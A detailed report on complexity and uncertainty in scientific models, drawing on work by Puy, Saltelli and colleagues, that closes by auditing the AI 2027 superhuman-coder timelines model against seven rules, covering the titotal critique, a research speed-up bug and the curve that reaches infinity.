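In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) measure a model's complexity by its effective dimension, which leaves out inputs and interactions with little influence. They define it in two ways, both based on the sensitivity indices described in the first section of this report.

One version, $k_t$, is the number of inputs with a total index above 0.05. The other, $k_s$, describes how many inputs have to act together to explain the model's behaviour. It is the smallest whole number for which

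$$\sum_{0<|u|\le k_s} S_u \ge 0.99$$

Here $u$ is any group of inputs, $|u|$ is the number of inputs in the group, and $S_u$ is the share of the variance that arises only when that whole group acts together. If a model only adds separate effects, $k_s$ is 1. In the job subsidy example, the two first-order indices sum to 0.96, so the analyst needs the interaction to reach 0.99, and $k_s$ is 2. Both total indices exceed 0.05, so $k_t$ is also 2. The 0.99 threshold is arbitrary, as Puy and colleagues acknowledge, and the 0.05 threshold is a convention.

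They first tested their idea on more than two million artificial models, generated by randomly combining 13 common types of curve and including interactions of different orders. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the results divided by the mean. Uncertainty tended to rise when they increased both the number of inputs and the order of the interactions. It also rose when they kept the number of inputs at 15 and added only interactions. But it did not necessarily rise when they added inputs without higher-order interactions, which fits the example of the four costs.

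They then examined models built to answer practical questions. One has ten uncertain inputs and simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste repository into a buffer, then into the surrounding rock and finally into drinking water.

| Part of the model reached | Influential inputs ($k_t$) | Interaction order ($k_s$) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1 | 1 |
| Buffer | 2 | 2 |
| Rock | 5 | 4 or more |
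| Drinking water and people | 6 | 4 or more |

The relative uncertainty grew at every stage, most of all between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit how much radioactivity leaves the buffer each year rather than the dose people receive, because nobody can predict the dose well. Regulators could defend this limit more easily, but they would still have to decide how much leakage is safe, which depends on what happens in the rock and the water.

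The team also compared three versions of an epidemic model. The simplest has no vaccination, the second includes it, and the third, the most detailed, distinguishes between vaccination strategies. The value of $k_s$ was 2 for the first version, 3 for the second and at least 4 for most of the groups in the third. The third version gave the most uncertain estimates, but the first two were almost equally uncertain despite their different effective dimensions. Puy and colleagues prefer the second version for questions about vaccination, because the first cannot be used to answer them and the extra detail in the third does not clarify what to do.

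An analyst has to run a global sensitivity analysis to calculate a model's effective dimension, so the measure is hardest to obtain for the largest and slowest models. Puy and colleagues suggest that people may trust detailed models partly because the detail makes the models hard to prove wrong.

### Weather forecasts and hidden errors

Weather models are very detailed, yet their forecasts are good. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, attribute this to modellers being able to treat the weather as a closed physical system for short periods and measure their errors. Forecasters can keep the details that improve their forecasts and drop the rest. Their success shows that complexity does not always make predictions worse, but it does not refute the 2022 findings, which concern models that nobody can check against suitable data.

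The 2022 tests also measured how widely estimates varied, not how close they were to the truth. *Mathematical models* (Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore, 2024) discusses O'Neill's 1971 conjecture that an overly simple model has systematic errors because of what its builders left out, while an overly complex one is imprecise because of all its uncertain inputs. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose a simple model's estimates are 30 units too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Its typical error is $\sqrt{30^2 + 10^2}$, or about 32. If a detailed model's estimates are only 5 units too low on average but have a standard deviation of 25, its typical error is about 25.

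The detailed model is better, although its estimates are two and a half times as widely spread. A modeller with no data to check against can see each model's standard deviation but not its bias, and may well choose the worse model.

Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about energy modelling in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*. They call complexity a root cause of uncertainty, but point out that a real system's uncertainties exist whether or not anyone models them. Some of the extra uncertainty in a detailed model was therefore already present in the system but missing from the simpler model. Puy and colleagues seem to accept this, since they describe their position as "model responsibly" and not "simple is beautiful".

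Adding detail to a model can also introduce coding errors. Puy and Saltelli note that the Imperial College COVID-19 model had about 15,000 lines of code, and that commercial software has roughly 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the model would contain between 15 and 375 errors, though most might be harmless.

Adding detail to a model sometimes changes its results very little. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) report in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* that a simple linear regression on irrigated area closely reproduces the irrigation water use that large global models calculate. But the regression may share those models' errors, and it could not predict the effect of installing more efficient sprinklers on the same land.

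Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, give the example of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how children's lives would turn out. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were similar and, when checked against real outcomes, only slightly better than those of a simple baseline model.

### Running every defensible version of a model

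A modeller has to choose the data, the equations, the boundaries of the system and a way to fill gaps. In "modelling of the modelling process", an analyst lists the defensible options for each choice and runs the model with every combination, or with a random sample if there are too many. Three datasets, four equations, two boundaries and five ways to fill gaps give 120 versions of the model. The analyst reports the full range of results and uses sensitivity analysis to find which choices matter most.

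Many researchers do robustness checks but often change only one choice at a time. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* describes researchers who varied five kinds of choice together to see how much the sign and statistical significance of their main results changed.

Puy and colleagues' 2022 study includes a small example of the method, about estimating how much water farmers need for a wheat crop. Modellers start with the water that a reference crop, such as grass, would lose to the air, adjust this for wheat, and then work out how much water farmers have to withdraw. There are about 50 equations for the first step and no agreement on which is best. Two of the most popular, Priestley–Taylor and FAO-56 Penman–Monteith, can give results that differ by a factor of two or more.

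The team added an input that chose between the two equations at random in each run. In the final step, this slightly raised the number of influential inputs, from 5 to 6, and the interaction order, from 2 to 3, but the estimates varied much more than with either equation alone. A modeller who used only one equation would therefore have reported far too narrow a range, and even the wider range covers only two of the 50 equations.

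A much larger experiment shows how far results can diverge when researchers make such choices independently. Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore cite a 2022 study by Breznau and others in which 73 teams estimated the effect of immigration on public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from positive to negative, and differences in the teams' recorded choices explained only about 5% of the variation. Interactions between choices could be part of the reason. For instance, dropping a group of countries might change the answer only when combined with a particular statistical method. A single analyst can use a computer to test every combination, including those that the 73 teams would not try.

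Deciding what counts as defensible is harder. An analyst can make any result look uncertain by including poor options, or robust by excluding awkward ones. Choosing between two equations with equal probability treats them as equally credible, which is wrong if the evidence favours one.

### How confidently modellers write

Puy, Bacon and colleagues wanted to know whether modellers state their findings more confidently than the evidence allows. They collected about 756,000 papers from 14 fields:

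- five in the humanities: philosophy, classics, history, literary theory and archaeology
- five in physics: astrophysics, metrology (the science of measurement), electromagnetism, hydrodynamics and thermodynamics
- epidemic modelling, water modelling and integrated assessment modelling, which combines climate and economics
- weather modelling, as a benchmark with a good record of prediction.

The team labelled about 17,000 sentences from abstracts by hand, then used them to train and test a language model that picks out sentences stating a paper's findings. The model was right 92% of the time. They also counted 176 "boosters", such as "show" and "accurate", and 196 "hedges", such as "may" and "suggest", and divided the total for boosters by the total for hedges.

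Philosophers, classicists and historians used more hedges than boosters, while researchers in all the physical and modelling fields used more boosters than hedges. Epidemic, water and integrated assessment modellers all had higher ratios of boosters to hedges than astrophysicists. Between 2010 and 2022 this ratio rose by 173% in integrated assessment modelling and by 35% in water modelling. Water modellers also used more numbers in their claims than researchers in any of the physical fields, including thermodynamics.

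Assertive wording does not by itself show unjustified confidence. The sentence "We show that accurate forecasts are impossible" contains two boosters and no hedges. Weather modellers also write assertively and use many numbers, and their record justifies their confidence. The team also sampled the fields differently, taking physics and humanities papers from ten journals per field but finding modelling papers by searching for the names of particular models. Papers that apply a named model may be more likely to report numerical results.

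Puy and colleagues reply that differences in writing style would not produce such an orderly progression from the humanities to physics. But the progression could also arise because researchers in more quantitative fields use more words like "show" and "accurate", whether or not their results are reliable.

The team's closer reading of water research is better evidence. Of 2,942 papers that used large water models, 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and only about 30% of those contained a formal sensitivity analysis. Most analyses of the models' output changed one input at a time. Half the analyses covered seven inputs or fewer, while two of the best-known models have 30 and 44 parameters. The team also read all 2,942 abstracts. Most presented results as conclusive, and few gave ranges or error margins.

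They conclude that about 90% of the papers may have reported numbers without a rigorous uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. This estimate is probably too high, because they did not look for analyses in the full text of the other 1,964 papers or count studies that measured uncertainty without ranking its causes. Still, many water modellers write with more confidence than their testing supports. The team did not review papers on epidemic or integrated assessment models in the same way, and relied instead on other studies, including the analysis of CovidSim described in the previous section. A more direct test would be to compare assertive and cautious forecasts with what later happened.

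### Digital twins of the Earth

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical object that engineers update with live data and use to help make decisions. Destination Earth, a European project launched in 2022, aims to build one for the whole planet, including human activity. In *Digital Twins of the Earth Between Vision and Fiction*, Saltelli, Melsen and Puy (2025) argue that such a model would take the problems of complexity to an extreme.

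Their technical objection is that a twin would combine many already complex models, making thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analysis hardly feasible. Its output would also be enormous. Puy and Saltelli report that the 100 models in a recent international climate comparison produced about 80 petabytes of data, and that this could reach 45,000 petabytes at one-kilometre resolution. Some supporters suggest that users could query the results through a chatbot, but users would then rely on the chatbot to explain the twin without being able to check either.

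Saltelli and colleagues also object that a digital twin of the planet would shift power towards its builders, who are mostly at institutions in rich countries. In conservation, for example, sensors detect some species better than others, so a twin could draw attention to species that are easy to monitor and away from those that most need protection. The people affected by the model would have little chance to influence it, whereas a doctor can fit a digital twin of a heart to an individual patient.

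Supporters of finer climate models expect them to simulate storm clouds directly. Coarser models approximate these clouds with simplified formulas, so the extra detail could remove a doubtful assumption. Scientists can also check a digital twin's short-range forecasts against the weather every day. Saltelli and colleagues reply that success with weather does not naturally carry over to predicting the climate and planning for it. They are right that daily checks are little help in judging a forecast for 2080. But they argue mainly from philosophy and sociology and did not test a twin, so they give reasons for suspicion but no evidence that twins perform poorly.

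They want funders to support a variety of models instead of one comprehensive system. Their alternatives include Earth system models of intermediate complexity and climate "storylines", in which researchers work out how a particular event, such as a past flood, might unfold in a warmer world. A planner could use these alongside a digital twin, but the alternatives and the twin compete for the same money.

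### Sharing responsibility for a model

Most of the advice so far is for modellers. *Reflecting and acting on the social aspects of modeling*, a hydrology paper by Remmers, ter Horst and colleagues, argues that the people who fund, commission and use models share responsibility for them. In one of its examples, public prosecutors investigated the modellers who had estimated nitrogen emissions for a planned airport in the Netherlands, because there were clear signs that they had made every modelling choice to keep the figure low. The paper points out that the client also had an interest in the result.

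Remmers and colleagues suggest that clients pay for the time modellers need to document their assumptions, and that users ask modellers how much they trust their own results. Modellers could also publish a "positionality statement", which explains how their background and position influenced the study. The manifesto included a call for modellers to state their values, but Remmers and colleagues also give separate tasks to clients, supervisors and teachers.

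People affected by a model can also build their own. In Iran, officials used a hydrological model to justify transferring water to the city of Isfahan, arguing that the water would otherwise be "lost" to the Persian Gulf. Upstream communities responded with a model that included the ecological damage and their own livelihoods, and under those assumptions the transfer was no longer justified. Few communities have the skills or money to do this, and Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore note that such counter-models are harder to spread than rival statistics.

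When many people share a duty, each can leave it to someone else. Remmers and colleagues don't say who should be held responsible for a bad result when the client and the modeller blame each other. A contract could settle this by naming one person who must approve the assumptions.

People may also follow the advice as a ritual. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate the ritual use of models with a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather officer in the Second World War. Statisticians in his unit found that its month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

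Modellers could also paste the same positionality statement, or the same paragraph on the seven rules, into every report. Remmers and colleagues admit that their suggestions "sound like a recipe" and ask readers to adapt them to their own circumstances. This flexibility makes empty compliance harder to spot, because an outsider has no fixed standard to apply. An auditor could instead ask whether the exercise led the modellers to change anything, such as widening a range or withdrawing a result.

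### Prediction or explanation

Aldana and colleagues propose six principles for models of social systems: modellers should state their aims, explain their assumptions and perspectives, match the model to what is at stake, quantify uncertainty, share code and data where possible, and collaborate across disciplines. Most of these principles are close to the manifesto's, but Aldana and colleagues put more emphasis on whether a model is meant to explore possibilities, explain past events or predict future ones. They also defend simple models that suit their purpose.

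Thomas Schelling's model of housing is a simple model that people have misused. It shows that a city can become highly segregated even if each household has only a mild preference for neighbours like itself. The model is useful for exploring what could happen, but it is misleading as an explanation of segregation in the United States because it leaves out discrimination in policy and lending. It is simple enough for anyone to check, but checking its arithmetic would not reveal that omission.

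Elder and colleagues are more sceptical about prediction, at least for long-term energy planning. They report that past projections have differed greatly from what happened, and that around 2000 most energy models gave almost no role to solar power, which is now central to planning. They calculate that if a system has 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than three standard deviations from its mean. A projection that puts every input near its average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen.

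Elder and colleagues would use models to find explanations that people can test in other ways. Suppose a model shows 20–50% more onshore wind power being built when the government takes on some of the investment risk. They would look for the cause of this result instead of reporting it as a forecast. In their example, the cause is that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. Other researchers could check this without trusting the model. The team recommends exploring many uncertainties, trying to disprove the explanation, and describing it and its limits in plain language. They know of no study, including their own, that does all three.

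But an economist could have given that explanation without a model, and it no longer includes the size of the effect. A grid company deciding how many power lines to build needs at least a rough estimate of how much wind power to expect. Elder and colleagues could reply that a range from an unreliable model is worse than no range, but without one the company would have to guess.

Aldana and colleagues accept prediction as a legitimate aim and note that a model built to explain can be less accurate when people use it to predict. The teams disagree partly because they have different kinds of forecast in mind. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge could compare the predictions with what had happened to the children, but nobody can check a 2050 energy projection before companies have to invest.

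## The AI 2027 timelines model examined by the seven rules

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems learn to do AI research and then surpass people at nearly everything. In the story, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. One of several quantitative supplements published with the story uses a model to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. The plan for feeding the world that Saltelli and Lo Piano audited in 2017 also combined calculations with a story set in the future.

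Nobody seems to have published a sensitivity audit of an AI forecast. The nearest equivalent is a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, published in June 2025 by a physicist who writes online as titotal. AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Neither side used the seven rules, so applying them here is new.

### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

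*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do all the coding involved in AI research, much faster and more cheaply than people. An AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer it employs, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler method in the AI 2027 timelines model extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every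 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024.

The two forecasters chose these inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | Same |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
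| Chance that doublings take a constant time | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

A year here means 2,000 hours of work. Lifland thinks an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would be enough. He raised the target to ten years on METR's tasks mainly because those tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the best engineers and did not know the code beforehand.

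Each run of the simulation has five steps:

1. Draw the inputs at random and pick one of the three curves.
2. Count the doublings between 15 minutes and the target, and add up the time they take.
3. Add the time needed to make the system fast and cheap.
4. Shorten the total, because better AI speeds up AI research along the way. Lifland assumed that AI made progress in algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast.
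5. Subtract the lead of internal systems.

Lifland's target is 16.3 doublings away. With the central values, step 2 gives 73 months to reach it if the doubling time is constant and 37 if it shrinks. Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings away, which takes 45 months with a constant doubling time and 29 with a shrinking one. Across thousands of complete runs, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

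### Eight runs of a simplified version

A small example shows how the main inputs combine. It is an illustration and leaves out steps 3 to 5. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and the target is either 167 hours (a month of work) or 20,000 hours (ten years of work). These targets are $n = 7.4$ and $n = 14.3$ doublings away. The first doubling takes $D = 4$ or $D = 7$ months. If every doubling takes the same time, the total is $Dn$. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is

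$$\frac{D(1 - 0.9^n)}{0.1}$$

| First doubling | Target | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 167 hours | 30 months | 22 months |
| 7 months | 167 hours | 52 months | 38 months |
| 4 months | 20,000 hours | 57 months | 31 months |
| 7 months | 20,000 hours | 100 months | 54 months |

Changing only the curve shortens the 30-month case by 8 months and the 100-month case by 46. An analyst who changed one input at a time from the 30-month case would rank the curve as the least important input, well behind the doubling time (22 months) and the target (28 months). Starting from the 100-month case, all three matter about equally, at 43 to 48 months each.

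Across the eight runs, the doubling time explains about 32% of the variance, the target 30% and the shape of the curve 26%. Interactions explain the other 12%, and more than half of that comes from the one between the curve and the target, because a shrinking doubling time saves more time when more doublings remain. These shares depend on the two values chosen for each input, but they show why a forecaster should not treat the shape of the curve as a minor detail.

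### Adding up the gaps

Lifland puts more weight on a second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI systems will average 1.5 on it, roughly what the best human could score with eight hours per task. They then list the abilities that such a system would still lack and estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each would take. Their median estimates were:

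| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last column comes from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. The simulation draws the gaps with a positive correlation, because if one ability proves hard to develop, the others probably will too. It then speeds up progress along the way, as in the first method. The median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

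A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters who list gaps tend to discover more of them once AI has crossed the first ones. A respondent accepts the warning but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder needs. The "anything else" row is there to cover such unlisted gaps. FutureSearch allowed almost three times as long for it as Lifland did, and neither had much evidence for the estimate.

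### Rule 1: what the mathematics is for

An auditor begins with the model's owner. The AI Futures Project says openly that it wants readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will soon match people at most work, so it has an interest in an early date. titotal complained that a casual reader would see the graphs, code and research supplements and assume that the dates came from well-founded extrapolation.

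The AI Futures Project replies that it never claimed the certainty of physics. The front page of AI 2027 described the scenario as a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and other evidence, and called predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task". The group concedes that the timelines supplement had no such warning, and in December 2025 it added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

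The supplement should have stated from the start that two forecasters chose most of these numbers by judgement. That would have led readers to ask the right questions, and the graphs made it easy to miss. But the evidence does not suggest that the authors hid it. Their tables gave reasons for each input, and they printed the FutureSearch forecast, which had a much later median, beside their own.

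The story's date raises a separate problem. According to a footnote on the front page, the scenario showed roughly the authors' mode, or most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland had 2030. A mode can fall well before a median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, in Lifland's version of the simpler model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027.

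In a comment under *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a member of the team recalls that by then it was too late to rewrite the story so that it happened a year later, so they published it as it was. Readers who assumed that the story's date came simply from the model were therefore mistaken. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website explaining the difference between its mode and its medians.

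Under Rule 1, an auditor also checks whether a model is larger than its task needs. titotal thought that this one had too many inputs for so little past data. The authors answered that leaving factors out would mean adjusting for them by intuition, and that stating the adjustments as numbers is more transparent. That is a good reason to include AI's effect on research, which could change the date by years, but a poor defence of the RE-Bench stage. When titotal said that the stage served no purpose, the authors replied that they "basically agree", blamed a lack of time and dropped it from their next model.

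### Rule 2: the curve that reaches infinity

The rule of assumption hunting applies directly to the shrinking doubling time, which has a large influence on the forecast date but little support. Lifland and Jurkovic described it in words, without an equation. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then $n$ doublings take $45(1 - 0.9^n)$ months, which never exceeds 45 however large $n$ is. With the central values, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, even without the simulation's added speed-up from AI doing research.

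titotal pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on that date. Suppose that AI systems in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, which are 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. They would need another 36 doublings to reach Lifland's target. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would add more than 13 years. With the shrinking curve they add 8 months.

The AI Futures Project confirms the algebra but says that forecasters should not change the starting horizon alone. It argues that doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, so a system limited to nanosecond-long tasks would face much slower doublings, and the forecaster should shift the whole curve to the right. This answers the thought experiment well, but the time until the horizon becomes infinite still equals the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage, and the project admits that it spent little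 time choosing the function. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months with a shrinkage of 5%, and after 30 months with 15%.

The supplement offered several arguments for a shrinking doubling time:

- METR's recent data showed faster doubling. The authors now agree that this is weak evidence, since it could be a temporary rise or a new constant rate.
- For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic said that it was unclear whether this would hold for AI.
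- Companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way. If the delay falls from 7 months to 1, two models that a company finished 24 months apart reach the public 18 months apart, so progress looks faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument.

A footnote added that a superhuman AI might have an infinite time horizon, although the authors doubted at the time that this followed from METR's definition. By December this had become their main argument for faster-than-exponential growth. They reason that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no longest task it can do. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, growth in the time horizon must at some point become faster than exponential.

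They support this with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times as fast as normal. Suppose a coder at normal speed has a 2% chance of finishing some very long task in the time allowed. The fast coder gets 100 tries in the same time and so has an 87% chance of at least one success, which is above the 80% that METR's measure requires. The calculation assumes that the coder can recognise a success and that the tries are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, the coder misunderstood the task and so failed every time.

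The second new argument is that progress should come more suddenly at long horizons because of the skills involved. An AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to get from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but to get from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks it mostly needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and these skills help with every long task. titotal was sceptical of this kind of claim, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

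Both arguments make it plausible that the curve bends upwards somewhere, but neither shows where. The AI Futures Project grants that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the infinite point. Lifland also tested the 10% figure by intuitively estimating how hard various doublings were relative to each other, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. By his estimates, the 10% figure makes the curve bend too fast at short horizons and too slowly at long ones.

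The group nevertheless concluded that its original 45% weight on this kind of growth was too low. It also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit METR's few data points and lead to very different futures. Hornberger and Spear gave a similar warning in 1981 about models with more adjustable inputs than measurements. The model fails rule 2 on this assumption, although the authors stated the weight and the 10% publicly.

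### Rule 3: wide results from some fixed inputs

The headline results are not spuriously precise. An interval from 2025 to 2039 is wide, and Lifland's interval for the second method ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside both models, also ran past 2050. titotal thought even these ranges severely understated the uncertainty, and the authors agreed "to some extent".

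In April 2025, two inputs inside the model had no range: the starting horizon and the 10% shrinkage. The authors say that varying the starting horizon would not have a large effect, and they are right, because doubling it to 30 minutes or halving it to 7.5 changes the date by only about 4.5 months. Lifland gave the shrinkage a range in an update dated May 2025, which moved the median by only a month. This does not show that leaving out the range was harmless, because the spread around a median can grow while the median stays in place.

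The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of starting date. The simulation began on 1 April with a horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached by its release on 24 February. GPT-5, released on 7 August, had a horizon of 26 minutes. The AI Futures Project calculates a doubling time of about 7 months counting from February and about 4 months counting from April. However, the second calculation counts the 4.2 months from April to August as 3.2. The correct figure is about 5.3 months.

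Another error affected the gap for cost and speed, which Lifland had put at 6.9 months, with a range of 1 to 48. In December 2025 he wrote that he had combined cost and speed wrongly. The corrected reasoning gives about 9 months from RE-Bench data and 22 from a wider set of price trends. Both lie inside the original range, which was wide enough to allow for the mistake in the central estimate.

The model has no input for a larger uncertainty, which is whether AI needs another fundamental breakthrough. A reader who works on AI safety, commenting under the reply, put the chance that it needs at least one above 50%. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough would take. If there is an even chance that AI needs one and it cannot arrive before 2028, any probability that the model gives for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 should be halved. Widening the ranges of the existing inputs would not have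 this effect.

### Rule 4: the error that a critic found first

The model's most damaging mistake was in step 4, where AI speeds up AI research. Lifland meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been

$$1 + \sqrt{(1.1 - 1)(8.5 - 1)} \approx 1.87$$

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

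Because the authors attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, the total rate of progress at the halfway point was about 2.0 times the 2024 rate, when it should have been about 1.4 times. Correcting this moves Lifland's median nine months later.

titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards, a test known as backcasting. In the past, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed research down compared with having no AI at all. This contradicted the authors' own estimate that AI had made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster. They had not run the test before publication, and they write that they would have found the bug if they had. Rule 4 asks modellers to do exactly this kind of checking before a critic does.

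titotal also found that the shrinking curve fitted past time horizons badly. According to the authors, this was largely the same bug, and a rough calculation without any research speed-up bears them out. METR's measure for GPT-3, from mid-2020, is about 2 seconds. Going back from 15 minutes in February 2025, the shrinking curve gives about 4 seconds. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 0.15 seconds, which is much too low.

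The authors admit that the corrected curve fits well partly by luck. They also say that a poor fit to early systems should not count for much, because METR measured those systems on a different kind of task. That is reasonable, but for the same reason the good fit should not count for much either.

The AI 2027 forecasters had invited criticism, and they paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Johnson's suggestions led to the May update, which allowed for diminishing returns to research and moved the simpler method's median to February 2029. With the bug fixed as well, the median moves to November 2029, 27 months later than the original. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%.

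The AI Futures Project calls corrections of this size normal in a young field. It cites another well-known AI forecasting model, by Tom Davidson, in which fixing errors in some key inputs would move the median from about 2040 to about 2030. The comparison makes the group look less careless, but it also gives readers another reason to distrust the dates from such models. The group still concluded that 2027 was plausible, though less likely than before, and a 30% chance is enough to support that conclusion.

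### Rule 5: open code and a graph from outside the model

The model passes the basic test of transparency. In *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, Jurkovic and Lifland published the code for both methods, put the inputs in a separate file that users can edit, and invited others to try their own values. Without this, titotal could not have tested the model, just as an outside critic could not have tested the proprietary childhood obesity model.

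The written reasoning is also detailed enough to check. To estimate the gap for working without feedback, Lifland started with 1 to 18 months for a first step. He judged that this step covered 5% to 50% of the way, so he multiplied by "2 to 10". He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, because progress on the earlier gaps would already have covered most of the distance. An AI chatbot combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months. But if a step covers only 5% of the way, the factor should be 20, not 10. If the three ranges are treated as independent and lognormal, a factor of 2 to 20 reproduces the chatbot's result, while a factor of 2 to 10 gives 0.7 to 27 months. So the 10 is probably a slip in the text, and the simulation used the right range.

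Elsewhere the text and the code told readers different things:

- The supplement labelled one curve "exponential", but once the simulation adds AI's effect on research, that curve also grows faster than exponentially. The authors have added a note.
- The supplement fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which put the 1.5 score in 2026. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors say that the fit informed these dates, and they have made this clearer.
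- The supplement stated that changing the maximum possible RE-Bench score would make little difference. This holds only for the values they tried. A curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5.

The ceiling deserves more scrutiny than either side gave it. Lifland and Jurkovic gave it a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Yet they calculated that METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores average 1.67 over the benchmark's seven tasks, of which the forecast uses five. They mention that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the date by about half a year.

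titotal made an error of this kind too, by accusing the authors of leaving their chosen RE-Bench dates out of the supplement. The dates were there, and titotal withdrew the charge.

The most serious mismatch concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website, which the authors also shared on social media. It showed past time horizons and a steep curve extending into the future. titotal established that the model had not produced this curve. Lifland had meant to draw a simplified version in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last, although the model used 10%. The authors later discovered that the code had mistakenly applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon. The published curve lay at the edge of what the model's runs predicted for 2025.

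Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had meanwhile pointed to new AI systems whose results fell near the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and said that Lifland had run out of time to plot a real run. It also argued that the graph understated its case, because the model's typical run predicted lower time horizons for 2025 and recent progress would have looked even faster by comparison.

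That is correct about the speed of progress. But people were using the graph to judge how well the forecast fitted the data, and the curve did not come from the model, so a good fit cannot support the model. The authors accept that the new results were mostly evidence about speed, not about whether doubling times were shrinking. The website now has a revised graph that includes runs of the model.

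### Rule 6: a forecast that leaves out government action

The model estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, assuming that no government or company deliberately slows AI down and that no war, pandemic or major supply problem gets in the way. These assumptions are sensible for researchers who want to know how fast the technology could move. A legislator deciding whether to slow it down would need a different calculation, because the model assumes no such intervention. The pandemic projections of deaths without any control measures had the same limitation.

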